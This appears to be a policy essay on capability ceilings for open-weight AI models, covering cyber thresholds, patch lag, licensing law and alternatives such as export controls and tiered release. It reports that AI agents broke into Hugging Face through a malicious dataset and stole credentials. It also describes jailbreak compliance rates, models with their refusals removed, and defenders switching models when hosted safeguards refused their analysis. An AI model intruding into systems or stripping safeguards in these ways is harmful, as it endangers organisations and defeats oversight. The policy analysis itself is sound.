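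### Who has to observe a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold, such as a set score on a hacking test, doesn't rise when a rival publishes a stronger model. But it protects the public only while every developer able to pass it holds back. If 12 developers could pass it, and each had a 90% chance of observing it independently of the others, the chance that all 12 would do so is

0.9^12 ≈ 0.28.

The odds improve if one law covers many of them, since their decisions are then no longer independent.

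Lambert argued in July that only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open-weight models, and that the world was not close to one. If the United States banned a model that remained legal in China, he wrote, a bad actor could still get it easily, while law-abiding Americans would lose it. He also expected any threshold for government review to rise more slowly for open-weight models than for closed ones, partly because closed developers lobby more effectively. A fixed threshold could keep blocking American releases long after people could download stronger models from elsewhere.

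He is probably right about a permanent ceiling, since training a model at a given level gets cheaper and more developers become able to do it. A temporary ceiling might need fewer participants. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models, were open-weight in August, and Chinese developers had built seven of them. If China and the United States both held their developers to a threshold, the public would have to wait for a developer elsewhere to reach it. The leading Chinese developers could cause some delay by themselves, though each would have a commercial reason to be the first to exceed the threshold.

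### Why the lag might widen

Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models' lag could grow to as much as nine months. Chinese developers had been renting advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, but the US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on such rentals. Z.AI reportedly postponed releases because it lacked chips. American companies have also made distillation harder. The nine-month figure is a rough projection, and the only measurement Tom's Hardware cites in support, Epoch's 6 to 7 months, covers only hacking.

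If Chinese developers keep deliberately weakening the hacking abilities of their public models, open models would fall further behind closed ones in this area. But progress on the leading closed models may slow too. Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* (2026). That would give open developers about two months to catch up if they kept their pace.

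### Repairing systems before an open model catches up

AISI calls the lag between closed and open models "preparation time". While only closed models have a new hacking ability, their developers can let selected defenders use it to find and fix flaws before anyone can use it without safeguards.

Mozilla's work on the Firefox browser is the best evidence that a few months can be enough time for defenders. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in February 2026, 14 of them serious, and that Mozilla shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Mozilla then got access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla credits both the models and better techniques for using them. Its *The zero-days are numbered*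 says defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

A fix doesn't protect people until they install it. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect slow updaters, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). That alone could take up most of a four-month lag. Attackers can also learn from the fixes where the flaws were. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn some recent fixes for Firefox and Windows into working attacks, and Epoch later found that GLM-5.3 could do so for several Firefox releases before users had received the update. Early fixes can therefore temporarily increase the danger to slow updaters, even from open-weight models that could not have found the flaws themselves.

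Papadatos, who opposes publishing models with dangerous capabilities, points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This is a reason to withhold such models, but it also suggests that a few months' delay would do little to help hospitals. Waiting also hurts defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July.

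Whether a delay is long enough depends on three periods:

time to find the flaws + time to fix them + time to install the fixes < delay.

In one invented example, a browser might need 4, 2 and 3 weeks, or 9 in total, which is well within a 17-week lag. In another, a hospital scanner might need 4, 12 and 52 weeks, or 68 in total, so even a nine-month delay would end well before the hospital was safe.

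Once an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview, researchers could test how much the delay helped by running that model on both the Firefox of early 2026 and the latest version. If it found many serious flaws in the old version and few in the new one, the delay would have given Mozilla time to fix most of what an attacker could have used. If it found many in both, Mozilla's hundreds of fixes would have left many serious flaws in place. Mozilla's monthly totals would give an earlier hint, because they should fall as flaws become harder to find, provided its engineers keep searching as hard.

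Firefox is an easy case because it has a capable security team and automatic updates. For hospitals and water companies, researchers would need to measure the share of machines still running vulnerable software on the day an open-weight model matching the closed one comes out. They could then compare break-ins at organisations whose suppliers had early access to the closed model with break-ins at those whose suppliers did not. If the first group fared no better, the delay did little to protect them, even if their suppliers had fixed many flaws.

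## What does a ceiling cost, and would other measures do better?

A ceiling most harms people who need the missing ability for legitimate work and can't get it elsewhere. Security teams are the clearest example, because they have to understand attacks to stop them. Most alternatives to a ceiling take effect before a developer publishes a model's weights. After that, only controls on computing and stronger defences against the attacks themselves still help much.

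### Research, prices and suppliers

Open-weight models have supported a great deal of safety research. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used versions of Meta's Llama models to develop attacks, defences or tools for examining a model's internal workings. The unlearning experiments described earlier also needed weights that researchers could change, but most used models too small for any proposed ceiling to affect. A ceiling on stronger models would mainly hold back research on the removed abilities. For example, researchers could not use a model with weak hacking skills to test how well unlearning suppresses strong ones.

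Open weights also keep prices down. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, and competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that a market with only a few closed providers would give them too much power, including over the rules meant to govern them. A general ceiling would make such a market more likely. A domain ceiling would do much less damage, because a business that uses a model to summarise contracts loses little if the model gets worse at hacking.

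If only American developers observed a ceiling, more users would probably turn to Chinese models. Chinese open-weight models already accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. The Manhattan Institute considers dependence on Chinese models a security risk. It cites tests by CAISI that used common jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

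That difference matters to a company running a customer chatbot, but much less to an attacker, who can strip the safeguards from any open-weight model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", a term for models with their refusals removed. The institute also acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in a Chinese model.

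According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls open weights "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in frontier models. If he is right, a ceiling might encourage that investment, though OpenAI would be one of the main beneficiaries.

### How Hugging Face investigated its intruder

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. To work out what it had done, the security team first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with closed models, using their developers' services. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the services blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the safeguards could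 not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

Hugging Face later named the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Its team switched to a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed to run faster, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the attacker's data and the credentials it referred to never left the company's systems. OpenAI then disclosed that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had carried out the intrusion (Fortune, 2026).

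The episode is only indirect evidence about capability ceilings, because the obstacle was a refusal. But a strict ceiling could have left Hugging Face worse off. The team got around the refusals by switching models, which would not have helped if every open-weight developer had removed the knowledge needed to recognise an exploit. The ceilings Moonshot and MiniMax describe are milder, and reading an attacker's log probably takes less skill than mounting the attack.

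Another defender, a security specialist named Krell, told SC Media that newer models' safeguards increasingly block legitimate analysis, which is why Krell still uses the older Claude Opus 4.6.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an incident. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, went further and said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. The blogger thezvi argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that defenders need a better model first, because if both sides get the same model at the same time, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching.

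Whether a ceiling does more good than harm depends largely on who can find a substitute. Roughly,

net benefit = A × a − D × d,

where A is the harm attackers would do with the removed ability and a is the share due to attackers who can't get it elsewhere. D is the harm defenders would prevent with it, and d is the share they can't prevent by other means. Suppose, with invented figures, that A is $100 million, a is 0.3, D is $60 million and d is 0.5. The ceiling then prevents $30 million of harm and causes $30 million. If the developer gives vetted defenders the full model and d falls to 0.2, the net benefit becomes $18 million. But if a rival publishes an equally able model, a might fall to 0.05 and d to 0.1, and the ceiling would do slightly more harm than good.

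### The open letter and Amodei's reply

Kimi K3's near-frontier performance alarmed Silicon Valley, and the Trump administration considered acting against Chinese open models. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies published a letter against restricting open weights. The copy on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), now has more than 200 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

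The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in models they can examine. They add that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

The letter contains no measurements to support the claim about safety, and relies instead on the success of open-source software. That comparison is limited because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer can read source code and correct a faulty line.

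Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days in a post for the company. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals. He favours keeping advanced chips from China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate to prevent AI-assisted biological weapons because that is in its own interest.

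Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defences would take years to put in place. The balance may differ in software, where companies can often ship a fix within weeks. He wants testing before release to settle such questions, but tests can only measure what a model can do, and the balance also depends on how quickly vaccine makers or hospitals can respond.

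Companies on both sides benefit from the positions they hold. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent servers to customers who run open ones. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model and would gain from weaker competition, although Amodei says that protecting the company has never been his goal. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence had drawn attention. Masnick objects that Anthropic opposes a ban while supporting restrictions on what makes open models good. Limits on chips and distillation would slow the Chinese developers who make most of the strongest open models, which is also Amodei's stated aim.

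### Are weights speech?

If the US government imposed a ceiling by law, developers could challenge it on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. A related case arose in the 1990s, when export rules restricted encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm, but the State Department refused permission for both his paper and his source code. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, holding that his source code was speech because cryptographers use code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court did not extend this protection to object code, the version that a computer runs.

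Rozenshtein (2024) considers it a mistake to summarise the ruling as "code is speech", as people often do, in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. The opinion has no legal force, because the appeals court withdrew it so that more of its judges could rehear the case, and they never ruled. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also gave First Amendment protection to encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third protected the source code of a program that unlocked DVDs, but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did and not at the ideas it expressed. So even if weights count as speech, developers may not have a right to publish them.

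Rozenshtein argues that weights are further from speech than source code is. Even a skilled engineer can't read an idea in billions of numbers whose main purpose is to control what a computer does. He allows for exceptions, such as a restriction that stopped people from using models at all, or someone publishing weights as a political protest. Another analysis in Lawfare argues nearly the opposite, that language models have a claim to count as "pure speech" because they are models of expression. A court that agreed could apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. Under the more lenient test in *Corley*, the government needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden speech much more than necessary.

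In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless of the answer. The Supreme Court set out the main ones in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. A licensing body must decide quickly, and to block a work, it must go to court and prove its case. Its officials also need definite standards, so that they can't refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant.

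For open-weight models, such a law could set a threshold for success at breaking into simulated networks and give an agency 30 days to test each model. If the agency did nothing in that time, the developer could publish the model. To block it for longer, the agency would have to convince a judge that the model was dangerous. A mandatory version of the White House's August framework would be easier to challenge than this law because the framework's definitions are vague. A limit on measured hacking ability would also be easier to defend than a list of subjects that developers must leave out of the training text, because such a list would look more like censorship.

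### What the alternatives can still stop

The table compares six alternatives by what they can still do after a developer has published a model's weights.

| Measure | What it stops once a model's weights are public |
|---|---|
| Staged or tiered release | Nothing |
| Small "analog" models | Nothing |
| Scheduled releases after independent tests | Nothing directly, though safer models may attract some users |
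| Export controls on chips and hosting | Some use that needs large amounts of computing, and some training of stronger models |
| Monitored access for vetted users | Nothing done with the downloaded model |
| Stronger defences in society | Some attacks, whatever model the attacker uses |

**Tiered release** makes openness depend on evidence of safety. Under Özcan and colleagues' proposed system, most models could remain open, but only credentialed researchers could download those above a danger threshold, much as biomedical databases restrict sensitive records. The main objection is that a single leak makes the restriction useless. If 200 institutions held a model's weights and each had a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Licence terms offer little protection, since Chinese researchers reportedly adapted a Llama model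 for military use even though Meta's licence prohibited it. Özcan and colleagues respond by proposing sandboxes for some research, which let people work with a model without receiving its weights. Even a temporary restriction can give defenders time to fix their systems.

**Analog models** would give researchers something to study while the strongest models stay private. Upadhyay and colleagues, of the AI company Martian, want any developer that releases a frontier model to publish a small relative of it within one to three months. The small model would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, and the developer would train it on the same data and then distil the large model into it. Researchers could develop safety methods on the small model, and the developer could apply them to the large one. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers used a 0.5-billion-parameter model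 to find a way of disabling a hidden trigger. The method cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to under 5% when adapted to models three to six times larger.

Frontier models can be thousands of times larger than that, and may have dangerous behaviours that no small model shows. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend regular reviews of whether the methods still transfer. Their size limit also allows quite large "small" models when the frontier model is very large. For a frontier model with 2.8 trillion parameters, like Kimi K3, the small model could have up to 140 billion, more than gpt-oss-120b has.

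The proposal's cost estimate is probably also too low. It puts an 8-billion-parameter analog at about $93,000, including 5,700 GPU-hours for the main training. At the speed O'Brien and colleagues achieved, those hours are enough to train on about 170 billion tokens, or 1% of the text Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Using all the text, as the proposal requires, would cost about $6 million at the same hourly price. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a frontier model could still afford that.

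**Scheduled open releases** could be required in exchange for an antitrust exemption. Antitrust law limits how far American AI companies can cooperate against theft and distillation, so they have asked Congress for an exemption. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it only to companies that promise to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes independent risk tests. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) also calls for the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

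An American company's open model must be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, but weak enough to be safe and to protect the company's main business. Suppose the best Chinese open model scores 60 and the danger threshold is 70. An American company could usefully publish a model that scores 65. If a Chinese developer then published one that scored 72, no American model could be both competitive and below the threshold. The institute replies that a suitable range exists now, though it may be narrow.

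**Export controls** can't restrict a file that people abroad have already downloaded, so Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues for applying them at chokepoints such as large data centres and the chips developers need to train stronger models. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so holding the model in memory would require at least 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Few people own that many, and a company that rents them out could check its customers. But gpt-oss-120b runs on a single GPU, and a group that can't run the largest model may be able to distil it into a smaller one.

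Controls on hosted models can also be very disruptive. Brief export controls in June 2026 required a licence before any foreign person, even one inside the United States, could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. A rule that gave companies time to set up checks would avoid some of this disruption, but a government that fears an immediate threat may not want to wait.

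**Monitored access** gives approved users more of a strong model's abilities, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber do. It also allows what Porteous and Kaplan call targeted denial, which they compare to GPS jamming. When Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards. CBS News notes that this is harder with open-weight models. The main objection to monitored access is that the company decides who counts as a legitimate defender and may leave out those who need help urgently. Companies could reduce this problem by approving security teams before an emergency. But a team like Hugging Face's might prefer to run a model on its own servers to keep stolen credentials and attack data in-house.

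**Stronger defences** target the harm instead of the model. Özcan and colleagues recommend teams that detect and respond to AI-assisted attacks, joint exercises between countries, and tighter oversight of laboratory equipment and the materials for biological or chemical weapons. Someone who has learned how to make a weapon still needs the materials, whichever model gave the instructions. These defences are slow and expensive to build, and they will miss some attacks. Özcan and colleagues accept this. They want governments to start now, while the threats are still fairly limited, and also to keep regulating the models.
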